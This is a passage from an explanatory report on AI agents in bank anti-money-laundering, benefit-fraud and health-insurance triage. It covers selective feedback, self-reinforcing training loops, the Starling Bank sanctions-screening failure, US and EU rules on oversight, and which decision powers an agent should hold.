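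Over 100,000 cases with full feedback, the learner would make at most 50 false alarms and 10 misses, or 60 mistakes in total. Under apple tasting, the best p is 1%. The learner may then make 1,000 unnecessary escalations and let through 1,000 cases it should have escalated before it has found the ten it needs to learn from. Together with the 50 false alarms, this raises the limit from 60 to 2,050. Helmbold and colleagues also proved a lower limit containing the same square root, so no method can avoid this growth on sufficiently hard problems.

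If the number of cases quadruples, the square-root term in the formula only doubles, so the rate of mistakes falls. But this is guaranteed only if the learner keeps escalating some cases it believes are innocent, however many alerts it handles. Random checks of closed alerts serve this purpose.

The model is simpler than a bank's situation. It treats a wasted review and a missed launderer as equally bad. The basic version also assumes that some fixed rule classifies every case correctly and that tasting reveals the truth, whereas a bank's investigation produces only an investigator's opinion. Raman and colleagues dropped the assumption of a perfect rule and found that regret, the number of mistakes beyond those of the best available rule, still grows roughly with the square root of the number of cases.

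A compliance team can also choose the order in which it opens alerts, which the classic learner cannot. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026) compare this to an employer who reads all the applications before deciding whom to interview next. They proved that on some problems, choosing the order can keep mistakes from growing faster than the logarithm of the number of cases. When no rule fits the labels perfectly, however, regret again grows at least roughly with the square root of the number of cases. Prioritising the queue well is worthwhile, but it doesn't make up for never looking at the closed cases.

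### Selective labels

The same gap makes it hard for a bank to test an agent on past alerts. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) explains the difficulty using bail as an example. A court finds out whether a defendant fails to return only if the judge releases him. Judges release the people they think are safe, so the released defendants are not a random sample, and researchers can't tell directly from the data how an algorithm that released different people would have performed.

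A model trained on the cases with known outcomes gives unreliable estimates for the rest when analysts chose which cases to escalate using information missing from the records. Suppose 1,000 alerts look identical on paper. Analysts phoned the branches before deciding and escalated the 100 customers whose explanations sounded wrong, and 40 of those turned out to deserve a report. A model that uses only the paperwork would put the risk of the other 900 at 40% as well, when it may be close to zero. The model can also underestimate the risk of closed alerts, if analysts escalate familiar patterns and close new ones they don't recognise. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) concludes that ignoring such hidden information produces inaccurate predictions and misleading evaluations.

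Lakkaraju and colleagues' partial solution, which they call contraction, relies on some decision-makers being more lenient than others. In a bank, some analysts escalate more alerts than others. Say two analysts each receive 1,000 alerts at random. The first escalates 120, and the second escalates 50, of which 12 deserve action. The bank has investigation results for all 120 of the first analyst's escalations, so it has the agent close the 70 it ranks as least suspicious. If 15 of the remaining 50 deserved action, the agent has found more than the second analyst did with the same number of escalations.

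This comparison works even if the analysts knew things that the agent didn't, as long as the bank assigned the alerts at random. Many banks send difficult alerts to senior staff, which would invalidate the comparison. The comparison also provides no information about the 880 alerts that even the cautious analyst closed.

Those 880 matter most if the bank plans to let an agent close alerts alone. Standard statistical corrections assume that every kind of case had some chance of being examined. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that this is rarely reasonable, because cases that people find very easy to dismiss never enter the labelled data. If every analyst closes refunds from a certain retailer on sight, the bank has no evidence about those refunds, and statistical corrections can't supply it. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic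 Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) still needs a similar assumption to get a single estimate, and also assumes that the recorded data account for how people selected the cases. Without these assumptions, its method gives only a range, and only for some ways of counting errors.

### What banks hear about the reports they file

Banks seldom get feedback, even on the cases they pursue all the way to a suspicious activity report. *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024), a review by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that there are no comprehensive government-wide data on the outcomes of illicit-finance investigations. According to another GAO report, quoted by MeriTalk, law enforcement agencies usually don't track how useful the banks' reports are, so FinCEN can't tell the banks.

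FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), which has the newest official figures, counts 4.8 million suspicious activity reports. The FBI's figures for five of its programmes, including complex financial crime and international terrorism, add up to about 20,000 reports that named people it was investigating, or roughly 0.4% of a year's filings. The share that some agency finds useful is presumably higher, since many other agencies search the same database and a report may become important years later. But the FBI's figure includes reports that gave it no new information, and a match in its files does not in itself give the bank any feedback.

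FinCEN also publishes much higher percentages, but these are shares of investigations rather than of reports. Of the investigations that the criminal division of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) opened that year, 88.6% had a main subject who already appeared in a suspicious activity report, a cash report or a similar filing. That figure can be high even if most reports never lead to a suspect. Only 11.7% of the division's investigations began with such a filing, and about nine in ten of those began with a suspicious activity report.

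User surveys don't show whether any one bank's reports were useful. In FinCEN's latest survey, 91% of respondents who search the data called it valuable for detecting and deterring crime, but they were rating the database as a whole. GAO found response rates of only 2 to 10% in the surveys from 2018 to 2022, and FinCEN still cautions that low response rates may limit the usefulness of the results.

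The best US figure for the share of suspicious activity reports that draw a response dates from 2017. Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness* surveyed 19 of the institute's member banks, which reviewed about 16 million alerts that year and filed more than 640,000 reports. Among the banks that kept track, a median of 4% of reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. If that share held for all 19, about 25,600 reports drew an inquiry, or one for every 625 alerts. The European figure is from 2014, when banks flagged almost a million suspicious transactions and authorities investigated one in ten, according to findings by Europol, the EU's police agency, reported in Hürriyet Daily News' *Europol urges action after record number of money laundering tip-offs*.

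Even an inquiry is weak evidence, because it shows only that someone was interested in the report, not that the customer committed a crime. Silence is even harder to interpret. It may mean that the report was worthless, that nobody has needed it yet, or that investigators used it without telling the bank. An agent trained to predict which alerts end in a report therefore learns the bank's own past judgments, with very little outside correction.

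The US government has tried to improve this feedback. According to GAO, a 2021 law directs the Justice Department to publish yearly statistics on how agencies use the reports and directs FinCEN to give more feedback. In March 2025 the IRS criminal division launched CI-FIRST (Feedback in Response to Strategic Threats), a partnership with financial firms. But the Justice Department had assigned the work on a unified database of outcomes to its drug-enforcement task forces, which ceased operations in July 2025. GAO still lists its recommendation for such data as open. A bank planning an agent today should assume that official feedback will remain sparse for the life of the system.

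### How many errors build up before anyone notices

With so little coming back, a fault can last a long time. An organisation can estimate the damage in advance:

errors before correction = excess errors per year × (time to discovery + time to repair)

"Excess" means errors beyond those the previous arrangement would have made. If a new version of an agent misses 200 more cases a year, and the bank takes 18 months to find out and another three months to fix it, the problem lasts 1.75 years. That is 200 × 1.75, or 350 extra misses, which cost $7 million at the earlier figure of $20,000 per miss.

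Time to discovery deserves more attention than repair time. Halving the repair time reduces the total to 325, while halving the time to discovery reduces it to 200. Technical teams usually have good control over repair time, because they can restore the previous version of the software. Time to discovery depends on feedback, and it has no upper limit if nobody examines closed cases.

The formula also assumes a steady rate of error. If the volume of cases grows, or if criminals find the gap and send more business through it, the total will be higher. The organisation should start counting from the day the fault began, which may be long before anybody suspected it.

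### Starling Bank: five and a half years without an answer

Starling, a British app-based bank, had a fault of this kind in its sanctions screening. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), a configuration error from 20 July 2017 meant that the system compared individual customers only with people on the UK sanctions list who had UK citizenship or residency, 39 of the 3,088 names.

An internal review found the error on 30 January 2023, after the system had produced no sanctions alerts on individual customers for seven months. The bank had no record of testing the screening when it installed the system or afterwards. It also had no regular figures on the number of alerts, which would have shown the drop to zero.

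Starling had corrected and tested the configuration by 10 February. The error had gone unnoticed for 2,020 days and took 11 to fix, so the bank was unaware of it for more than 99% of the time it was exposed. When Starling rescreened its 3.5 million active customers, the corrected system generated about 48,000 alerts. These were possible name matches, most of them probably innocent. The FCA says at least one person under sanctions had opened an account.

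Real matches are so rare that finding none could not have exposed the fault. In the Bank Policy Institute's survey, the median share of true matches in US sanctions screening was 0.00004%. At that rate, screening 3.5 million customers once would produce one or two true matches. A bank would usually report that it had found nobody, whether or not its system worked. The number of alerts was a much better signal, since a system that checks millions of names and never finds even a similar one is almost certainly faulty.

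In a letter of 11 March 2021, the FCA had also warned Starling that it was screening customers only against people with known links to the UK, contrary to its own policy, and had given little reason for accepting the risk. If discovery means the day someone at the bank had the necessary information, it came 22 months earlier, and the repair took 23 months instead of 11 days. The total time is the same, but this reading puts much of the blame on how the bank handled feedback it already had.

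The FCA fined Starling almost £29 million, partly for a separate failure in which the bank opened more than 54,000 accounts for higher-risk customers after agreeing not to. Finding out what the screening had missed took far longer than fixing the configuration. Starling's review of almost four million past payments ended only in September 2024 and identified potential sanctions breaches.

### How retraining entrenches a blind spot

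A faulty setting stays the same until somebody changes it, but an agent that learns from its own decisions can make an early mistake look like a well-supported conclusion.

A hypothetical bank has 10,000 cash alerts and 10,000 invoice alerts a year, and 200 in each group deserve a report. The agent can escalate 4,000 alerts to investigators, and for historical reasons it sends them 3,000 cash alerts and 1,000 invoice alerts. For simplicity, it chooses at random within each group. On average, the investigators then find 60 cash cases and 20 invoice cases that deserve a report.

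If the bank records every closed alert as innocent, its data now show three times as much laundering in cash as in invoices, although the true rates are equal. An agent trained on those data would reasonably split its next 4,000 escalations three to one. Investigators would again find 60 cases in cash and 20 in invoices, and the bank would take this as confirmation.

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) built a mathematical model of software that decides where to send police patrols. The model is an urn of red and black balls, with one colour for each of two districts. Each day the police draw a ball, send an officer to the matching district and put the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. The contents of the urn represent the software's estimate of where crime happens.

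When the districts have equal crime rates, the urn settles at a random proportion of colours rather than half and half. How likely each proportion is depends on the balls the urn started with. With one ball of each colour, every final proportion from 0 to 100% is equally likely. So the software's estimates don't converge on the true, equal rates, even after an unlimited number of patrols.

Unequal rates make the result more extreme. If officers find crime on 10% of visits to one district and 11% of visits to the other, a fair division would send about 52% of patrols to the second. In the urn model, all patrols eventually go there, because the slightly higher rate adds more balls, which lead to more visits and still more balls. Ensign and colleagues also simulated two areas of Oakland, California, using estimates of drug use. A fair division would have given the busier area 56.7% of the patrols,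 but it ended up with 100%.

All of this happened even though officers in the model found crime at exactly the true rate wherever they went. Bank investigators are less reliable, and they may look harder at the kinds of cases that produced results before.

Crimes reported by residents weaken the feedback loop, because residents call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. When Ensign and colleagues gave reported and discovered crimes equal weight, the patrols still settled at the wrong proportion, but the error was much smaller. For the two Oakland areas, their formula sends about 60% of patrols to one area, when the correct share is 56.7%. This result depends on residents reporting crime at the true rate in both areas, which they often don't.

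Triage pipelines differ greatly in how much outside feedback they receive. Card companies' customers dispute payments, whatever the fraud software decided. A bank looking for money laundering receives only a few inquiries and tips, so it has much less outside information to counter the feedback loop in which the system's own decisions shape the data used to train and evaluate it.

Ensign and colleagues correct the estimates by discounting what the police find in places they visit often. If patrols go to one district 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the software should ignore 90% of the crimes they discover in the first and 10% in the second. In their simulations, this brought the estimates close to the true rates. A bank could do the same by recording the probability with which it escalated each alert and giving more weight to findings from rarely examined groups. In the example,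 dividing 60 by 30% and 20 by 10% gives the correct figure of 200 for both groups. But the method can't help with a group that the agent never escalates, because a count of zero stays zero at any weight.

A bank can create this loop without retraining a language model, by giving the agent past closures as examples, rewriting its instructions until it agrees with last year's outcomes, or lowering the priority of alert types that the bank has always closed. Before using old decisions this way, the bank should mark which alerts a person investigated, which a person closed after a quick look, and which the agent closed alone. Only the investigated alerts provide much evidence about the customer, and that evidence is weaker if the investigator had read the agent's recommendation first.

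### What each pipeline can learn from

Feedback in the other two pipelines comes mainly from people who object, so it covers wrongful debts and refusals far better than wrongful approvals. It misses people who are too ill, frightened or busy to object, so a low number of complaints doesn't show that few decisions were wrong. The table lists the main signals, with typical times that each organisation should replace with its own.

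| Pipeline | Signal | When it comes | For which cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money-laundering alerts | Investigator's verdict, a proxy label | Days to weeks | Escalated alerts only |
| Money-laundering alerts | Inquiry from law enforcement | Months to years, usually never | A small share of filed reports, and occasionally a customer the bank never reported |
| Money-laundering alerts | Examiners' review of sampled accounts | At the next examination | A few accounts, including some that never raised an alert |
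| Benefit fraud flags | Claimant's reply and documents | Weeks | People the agency writes to and who answer |
| Benefit fraud flags | Appeal or tribunal decision | Months or longer | People who contest a decision |
| Benefit fraud flags | A later data match | Often the following year | Some closed flags, if the new records cover the same income |
| Health-insurance reviews | Appeal by a patient or doctor | Days for urgent treatment, months for disputed bills | Refusals that someone contests |
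| Health-insurance reviews | Bills and medical records after treatment | Weeks to months | Approved treatments, though a bill doesn't show that the treatment was necessary |
| Health-insurance reviews | The patient's later health | Months to years | Patients the insurer still covers, with no view of what the opposite decision would have done |

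## What the rules require and leave open

A bank must comply with the law even if it can't count the cases it misses, and legislators wrote most of the law on triage before AI agents existed. The table sorts the main documents into binding law, guidance and proposals. Courts and regulators can enforce binding law. Guidance describes how an authority approaches a subject, and a firm doesn't break the law merely by departing from it. A proposal has no force until the authority adopts it, and its wording may change before then.

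| Document | Force | Relevance to triage |
|---|---|---|
| US Bank Secrecy Act and its regulations | Binding law | Banks must run a monitoring programme and report suspicious activity |
| US joint answers on suspicious activity reports, October 2025 | Guidance | Banks need not document decisions not to file |
| US model-risk guidance, April 2026 (SR 26-2, OCC Bulletin 2026-13) | Guidance | Covers scoring models, leaves out AI agents |
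| OCC examiner framework, November 2026 (Bulletin 2026-54) | Guidance for examiners | Covers AI agents, sets no enforceable standard |
| FinCEN programme rule, April 2026 | Proposal, still pending in late October 2026 | Would judge programmes by their effectiveness |
| US Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act | Binding law | Restricts action against benefit claimants on the basis of a data match |
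| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | Binding law | Restricts fully automated decisions about people |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Binding law, with a postponed start for listed high-risk uses | Requires human oversight and logs |
| EU anti-money-laundering regulation, Article 76 | Adopted law that applies from 10 July 2027 | Requires human intervention in some decisions about customers |

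### What binds a US bank already

The Bank Secrecy Act and its regulations require a bank to have internal controls, independent testing, staff training and a designated compliance officer, and to report suspicious activity. These duties apply whether a person or an AI agent reviews the bank's alerts. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary of the newest federal guidance by the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that AI does not change the underlying obligations, but that its opacity and speed can make violations harder to detect.

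The Act doesn't require a person to review an alert. When the compliance leaders told KPMG that regulation required a human decision on each case, they were probably describing what they expect examiners to accept.

A bank has 30 days to file from when a review gives it reason to suspect something, but it is unclear whether an AI agent's finding starts that period. Suppose an agent finds a forged invoice on 1 March and ranks the case as low priority, and an investigator first reads the file on 10 April. The bank still has 30 days if the period began when the investigator read the file, but if it began with the agent's finding, the deadline has passed and the bank's own log is evidence of that. It is safer to count from the agent's finding.

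An agent that writes to customers must also keep suspicious activity reports confidential. In September 2026 FinCEN and the bank regulators issued a joint statement on this duty, which Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) summarises. A bank may not reveal that a report exists, but it may discuss the underlying transactions, ask where money came from, and tell a customer that it restricted an account over suspected fraud. An agent with access to the whole case file could easily reveal a report by mistake, so the bank might keep any mention of one out of the material the agent uses to draft letters.

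### Model-risk guidance without the agents

From 2011, US banks managed the risks of their statistical models under guidance known as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which together supervise US banks, replaced it with a shorter text. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. It excludes simple rule-based software and, in a footnote, generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving".

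These exclusions mean the guidance covers only part of a single pipeline. It does not cover the rule that adds up a customer's cash deposits over fifteen days, because that rule is simple arithmetic. It covers a scoring model that ranks the resulting alerts, but not an agent that reads the file and closes the alert, although the agent has the most authority of the three.

The guidance is voluntary, even for the scoring model. The agencies say they won't criticise a bank for not following it, although they may still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. First National Bank of Omaha has $34.6 billion, but its two agents are out of scope. For such tools, the agencies refer banks to their own risk management and governance practices.

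The OCC bulletin that announced the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew a 2021 statement on how model-risk principles applied to anti-money-laundering systems. The agencies planned to ask the public about banks' use of AI, including AI agents, "in the near future".

A bank can still draw on the guidance when it buys or builds an agent. The agencies recommend starting with a clear statement of purpose and generally validating a model before its first use. They also recommend "effective challenge", meaning critical review by experts who are independent of the developers and have enough standing to force a change. A bank that buys a model may not see the vendor's code or data, but it should learn how the product works and monitor its results.

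"Outcomes analysis", another part of validation, compares a model's output with what actually happened. It is harder to apply to money-laundering alerts. A lender can wait to see which borrowers repay, but a bank that closes an alert usually never learns what the customer was doing.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), published on 4 November as Bulletin 2026-54, does cover agents. Its title is the federal government's new term for all AI, introduced by an executive order that autumn. The framework is for OCC examiners. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves by it and that nothing in it is enforceable. A bank would still be unwise to ignore the framework, since examiners may use it when they review the bank's AI.

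The OCC suggests classifying each use of AI by the potential consequences of failure, the transfer of agency (how much power to act the bank has handed over) and the degree of human oversight. Technical sophistication matters less, since a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal text.

The framework includes the OCC's illustrative risk tiers for examiners. To make the classification easier to follow, the table below applies the three criteria to examples from an alert pipeline rather than reproducing those tiers. Risk generally rises from top to bottom.

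| Use | If it fails | Agency transferred | Human oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant drafts the narrative of a report | The investigator has a poor draft to correct | Writing only | Investigator approves the text |
| Agent recommends closing an alert | The bank misses a case if the analyst agrees | Gathering evidence and proposing an outcome | Analyst approves each closure |
| Agent closes alerts alone | The bank may miss every case of one type | Deciding the outcome | Supervisor watches and can stop the agent |
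| Agent blocks accounts alone | Innocent customers lose access to their money | Acting against customers | Supervisor watches, and customers complain |

According to Morrison Foerster's summary, examiners may also consider whether a decision is reversible, how sensitive the data are, what the agent has permission to do and which other systems depend on it. Reversibility is misleading in triage, because a bank can reopen a closed alert at any time but has no reason to do so unless somebody discovers the mistake.

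The framework describes human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop controls. It defines a person on the loop as having both the authority and the "practical ability" to intervene. A bank may choose between the two based on the consequences of an error, the agent's autonomy, the reversibility of its decisions and the volume of work.

The volume of alerts makes it hard for a supervisor to have the practical ability to intervene. The hypothetical agent described earlier closed 80,000 alerts a year, or about 320 per working day. One supervisor who tried to follow them all would have 90 seconds for each, with no breaks. To intervene in practice, the supervisor needs figures that show when something is wrong with a whole group of alerts, and the power to send that group back to analysts.

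The OCC also suggests that a bank write down what an agent should and should not do, which data it may access, and when a person must review its work or suspend it. It suggests monitoring rare events that could cause serious harm, as well as average performance. Monitoring rare events would be a sensible precaution against an agent whose misses are concentrated in one bad year.

State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September their umbrella group published its own questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners to use when inspecting AI, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

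### A proposal to judge results

FinCEN's April 2026 proposal would change the standard for a bank's whole anti-money-laundering programme, whatever technology the bank uses. FinCEN wants banks to move resources from low-risk to high-risk activity, give law enforcement more useful information, and end what it calls a "check-the-box" exercise. Once a bank had properly established its programme, bank regulators could take certain actions over how it ran the programme only for the most serious deficiencies, and only after consulting FinCEN.

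The Federal Reserve published a matching proposal in July that would concentrate enforcement on "significant or systemic" failures and largely disregard isolated, technical or immaterial ones. Both proposals were still not final on 26 October 2026, when Morrison Foerster reviewed the quarter's developments.

Banks hope to get credit for using AI under the new standard. FinCEN's summary of the proposal doesn't mention AI, so a bank would need to check the final rule for any such credit before relying on it. The protection for isolated errors may also help agents less than it helps people. An agent that misreads one type of invoice can repeat the mistake a thousand times, which makes it a systemic failure rather than the isolated error of an analyst who misreads one invoice.

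The proposal also depends on evidence that banks mostly lack. A bank can show that it moved staff to riskier customers, but it can hardly show that its reports were useful, because it hears back about so few of them. If examiners count reports or hours saved instead, they will reward an agent for speed.

FinCEN has continued to enforce the Bank Secrecy Act in the meantime. In August 2026 it fined UBS Financial Services $125 million for wilfully violating the Act. This was FinCEN's largest penalty under the Act against a securities broker-dealer, and its second against that firm.

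### US benefits and treatment approvals

US law on the other two pipelines mainly restricts actions against individuals. The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 covers many of the data matches that agencies use to check federal benefits. Before cutting or stopping a payment because of such a match, an agency must generally verify the information independently, tell the claimant what it found and allow time to contest it. In limited circumstances, an oversight board can waive verification when it has high confidence in the data.

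A Robodebt-style calculation would have trouble meeting this test, because averaged income doesn't show what a claimant earned in any particular fortnight. An AI agent could help by requesting payslips and comparing them with the claimant's declarations. If it only repeated the averaging and wrote a fluent explanation, the agency still wouldn't have verified the claimant's income.

In health insurance, a California law in force since January 2025 bars AI from denying, delaying or modifying treatment on grounds of medical necessity. A physician or another qualified health professional must make that decision. Federal rules for Medicare Advantage, the private plans that many older Americans choose in place of public insurance, require a suitable health professional to review any refusal on medical grounds before the plan issues it. Neither rule requires a person to review approvals, so insurers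 have much more freedom to let an agent approve requests than refuse them.

### Europe: decisions about people

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Stopping a benefit would normally have such an effect, and closing a bank account often would. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the firm relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the outcome. Decisions based on health data must meet stricter conditions, and these affect almost everything a health insurer does.

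In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice limited firms' ability to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the machine recommends. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and she asked SCHUFA how the score was calculated. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that people would otherwise have no effective protection, because the lender couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA wouldn't have to.

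The same reasoning could apply to an agent that recommends closing customers' accounts. If staff accept nearly every recommendation, a court may find that the recommendation was the decision. High agreement alone doesn't prove this, since the agent may usually be right. The bank needs evidence that its staff examine the cases and can disagree.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, attaches most of its duties to high-risk uses, many of which it lists in Annex III. The list includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. It also includes systems that assess creditworthiness, except those that detect financial fraud. For life and health insurance, it includes risk assessment and pricing but doesn't mention claims review. It also doesn't mention banks' monitoring for money laundering.

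A benefits agency that uses an AI agent to reclaim overpayments therefore faces heavier duties than a bank that uses one to close alerts. Calling the system "fraud detection" won't necessarily exempt the agency, because the fraud-detection exception is part of the entry on creditworthiness. Under Article 6(3), a listed system that does only narrow or preparatory tasks may avoid high-risk classification, but not if it profiles individuals, as a fraud score usually does.

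Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisation must also monitor the system and keep the logs under its control for at least six months.

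The Act originally applied these high-risk duties from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. An organisation that relies on the later date should check the text in force, because without the amendment the duties would already apply.

Banks will soon have a more specific rule. Article 76 of the EU's 2024 anti-money-laundering regulation, which applies from 10 July 2027, allows them to take decisions through automated processes, including AI, on three conditions:

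- The system may use only data that the bank obtained through the customer checks the regulation prescribes.
- "Meaningful human intervention" must accompany decisions to accept, refuse or keep a customer, to carry out or refuse a one-off transaction, or to change how closely the bank checks a customer.
- The customer may obtain an explanation and challenge the decision, except where it concerns a suspicion report.

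The first condition could affect an agent like OnePay's, which searches the open web, because a European bank would have to be able to justify each search as part of its customer checks. The second condition doesn't mention closing an alert. Closing one is arguably a decision to keep the customer, but a bank could answer that it made no decision about the relationship. Until a supervisor or court settles this, a bank that lets an agent close alerts alone in the EU is taking a legal risk, and should at least have a person review closures that affect whether a customer stays or how closely the bank watches them.

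### Did the old rules hold back useful tools?

In the US, the OCC (2026) described the new model-risk guidance as part of an effort to reduce "unnecessary burden" and match examinations to risk. The old guidance was never binding, but many banks treated it as if it was. In 2025 the OCC had to tell community banks that it did not require them to validate their models every year. A bank that expects months of validation each time a vendor updates a product may reasonably decide to keep its old rules, even if 95% of the alerts they produce are false.

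The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) made a similar argument about another OCC proposal, which would exempt more banks from a set of uniform standards. The firm noted that banks had explored AI as a compliance tool for many years, and said the proposal would let the exempted banks invest further in new ways of managing risk. Delaying such investment may also be getting riskier. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) describes an OCC warning that AI makes fraud easier and increases the speed and scale of cyberattacks.

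The spread of agents suggests that the old guidance was less of an obstacle than its critics claim. Nasdaq Verafin counted more than 650 institutions using its agents by June 2026, two months after the change, and banks seldom choose and install such software that quickly. The guidance may have affected how much authority banks gave their agents more than whether they adopted them. FNBO, OnePay and the first users of the FIS agent all kept people in charge of investigations, which was arguably a sensible way to start.

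Critics object that the agencies have removed the old guidance without replacing it with a standard for AI agents. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that SR 26-2 leaves the job to banks' existing departments, from procurement to internal audit, whose working assumptions predate AI that acts unprompted. The OCC later answered some of these questions for examiners in its framework, but the framework created no duty for banks.

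In November 2025 a bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general, concerned about gaps in federal AI law, asked Congress not to block the states from regulating AI. Attorneys general can also use laws that don't mention AI. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest over allegations that included unfair outcomes from an AI lending model.

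Patrick Harker (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, takes a middle position in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*. He accepts that federal guidance stopped short of rules but argues that examiners already have tools to make sure AI systems operate safely.

Harker is right that agents don't operate outside the law. A bank that fails to report suspicious activity can't use a footnote in SR 26-2 as a defense. But liability deters careless automation only if somebody discovers the failure. A borrower whom a model treats unfairly may complain to an attorney general, and a patient can appeal a refusal. Nobody complains about a wrongly closed money-laundering alert, so the critics' case is strongest for these alerts.

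Examiners are among the few outsiders who might find such an error, and their role is narrowing. *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the two agencies limited supervisory lookbacks and told examiners to focus on material financial risks. A laundering network that pays its fees on time may pose no immediate financial risk to the bank. Regulators could keep the new flexibility and still make up for much of the lost scrutiny by requiring banks to check a random sample of the alerts their agents close and report the error rate. This rule would apply equally to any technology and wouldn't require anyone to validate a language model in detail.

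### What a firm must be able to show

None of these documents lists everything a firm should keep. Together, they make it prudent for any firm with an agent in its pipeline to be able to name a responsible person, show a record of each decision and prove that its oversight works.

The Bank Secrecy Act already requires a designated compliance officer, and the OCC's framework suggests naming accountable executives and an owner for each use of AI. The American Banker article asks whether a bank could name the individual responsible for every agent in its critical processes "without making a phone call first". The owner should be one person, not a committee, and needs the authority to suspend the agent without asking the managers whose costs it reduces. At TD, employees could identify a gap in the monitoring, but a senior manager could refuse to close it.

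Under the October 2025 answers, US banks do not have to document decisions not to file. This saves analysts time, but a bank has little reason to exempt an AI agent, which can record its decision and evidence with almost no extra work. If the bank keeps only a sentence such as "activity consistent with business profile", nobody can later find out whether the agent misread an invoice or never opened it.

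A useful record would include:

- the version of the model and the instructions it was using
- the documents and data the agent opened, as they were at the time
- any source it tried and failed to open
- its recommendation and stated reasons
- the name of anyone who approved or changed the outcome, and when

The evidence matters more than the stated reasons, because a language model's explanation may not accurately describe how it reached its answer. The AI Act's minimum of six months for keeping logs would be too short for many errors to come to light. TD began reporting the Ponzi scheme about three years after the payments started. Keeping records of closed alerts for five years, as banks do for filed reports, would cover such a delay, but the firm has to reconcile this with privacy law and restrict who can read the records.

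**Evidence of oversight.** A firm needs more than a policy stating that a person approves every decision to prove that oversight takes place. After SCHUFA, a European firm should be able to show how long reviewers spend on a case, what evidence they see besides the agent's summary, and how often they overrule it. A US bank whose supervisor is on the loop should be able to show that the supervisor has stopped the agent, at least in a drill, and that analysts took over its work. The firm has to test separately whether reviewers notice the agent's mistakes.

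The firm also has to hand over the information it holds when an authority asks for it. In July 2026 Swedbank agreed to pay New York's financial regulator $50 million for withholding information during an investigation. According to Morrison Foerster, the penalty was for the bank's lack of candour, not the underlying anti-money-laundering conduct.

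## Choosing which decisions the AI may take alone

Records and a named owner help after something has gone wrong, but the firm first has to decide what its agent may do without asking anyone. Asking how autonomous the agent should be is too broad, because one agent can hold several powers and the firm can grant or withhold each separately.

### Seven separate powers

| Power | A typical error | When the error shows | Can the firm undo it? |
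|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering evidence | The agent skips a source | At review, if the log lists failed searches | Yes, by searching again |
| Drafting | A summary leaves out the one odd payment | At review, if the reviewer opens the documents | Yes, until somebody relies on the text |
| Ranking | A serious case goes to the bottom of the queue | When staff reach it, which may be never | Yes, but not the harm done by waiting |
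| Escalating | An innocent case gets a full review | Days or weeks later, when the investigator finishes | Mostly, at the price of the investigator's time |
| Closing | A deserving case gets no further review | Months or years later, or never | In principle, but nobody has a reason to reopen it |
| Acting against a person | An innocent person loses an account, a benefit or a treatment | Days or weeks later, if the person objects | Partly, since money can go back but a missed treatment may not help later |
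| Changing rules or thresholds | A whole class of cases stops raising alerts | Often years later, as with TD's Zelle rules | The rule, yes, but the missed cases only through a costly re-examination |

An agent that is only allowed to rank alerts can, in effect, close some of them. If 500 alerts arrive each day and the staff can read 400, the agent chooses which 100 go unread. A bank should count any alert still unread after a fixed period, say 30 days, as closed by the agent, and include it when measuring errors.

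Gathering evidence can also have serious consequences. Under Robodebt, the government raised debts against people who didn't answer its letters. An agent that writes to claimants for payslips and sets a deadline would have part of the power to create a debt, even if it is only assigned to gather evidence.

### Why closing counts as an action

Closing an alert settles the case, even though it can look like doing nothing because the customer notices no change. Because of selective feedback, it also removes the main way of learning whether the agent was right.

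Wrongly closing an alert can also make another wrong closure more likely. If the same customer triggers a new alert six months later, the analyst finds the earlier one in the file with a plausible explanation, and may take that as a sign of innocence.

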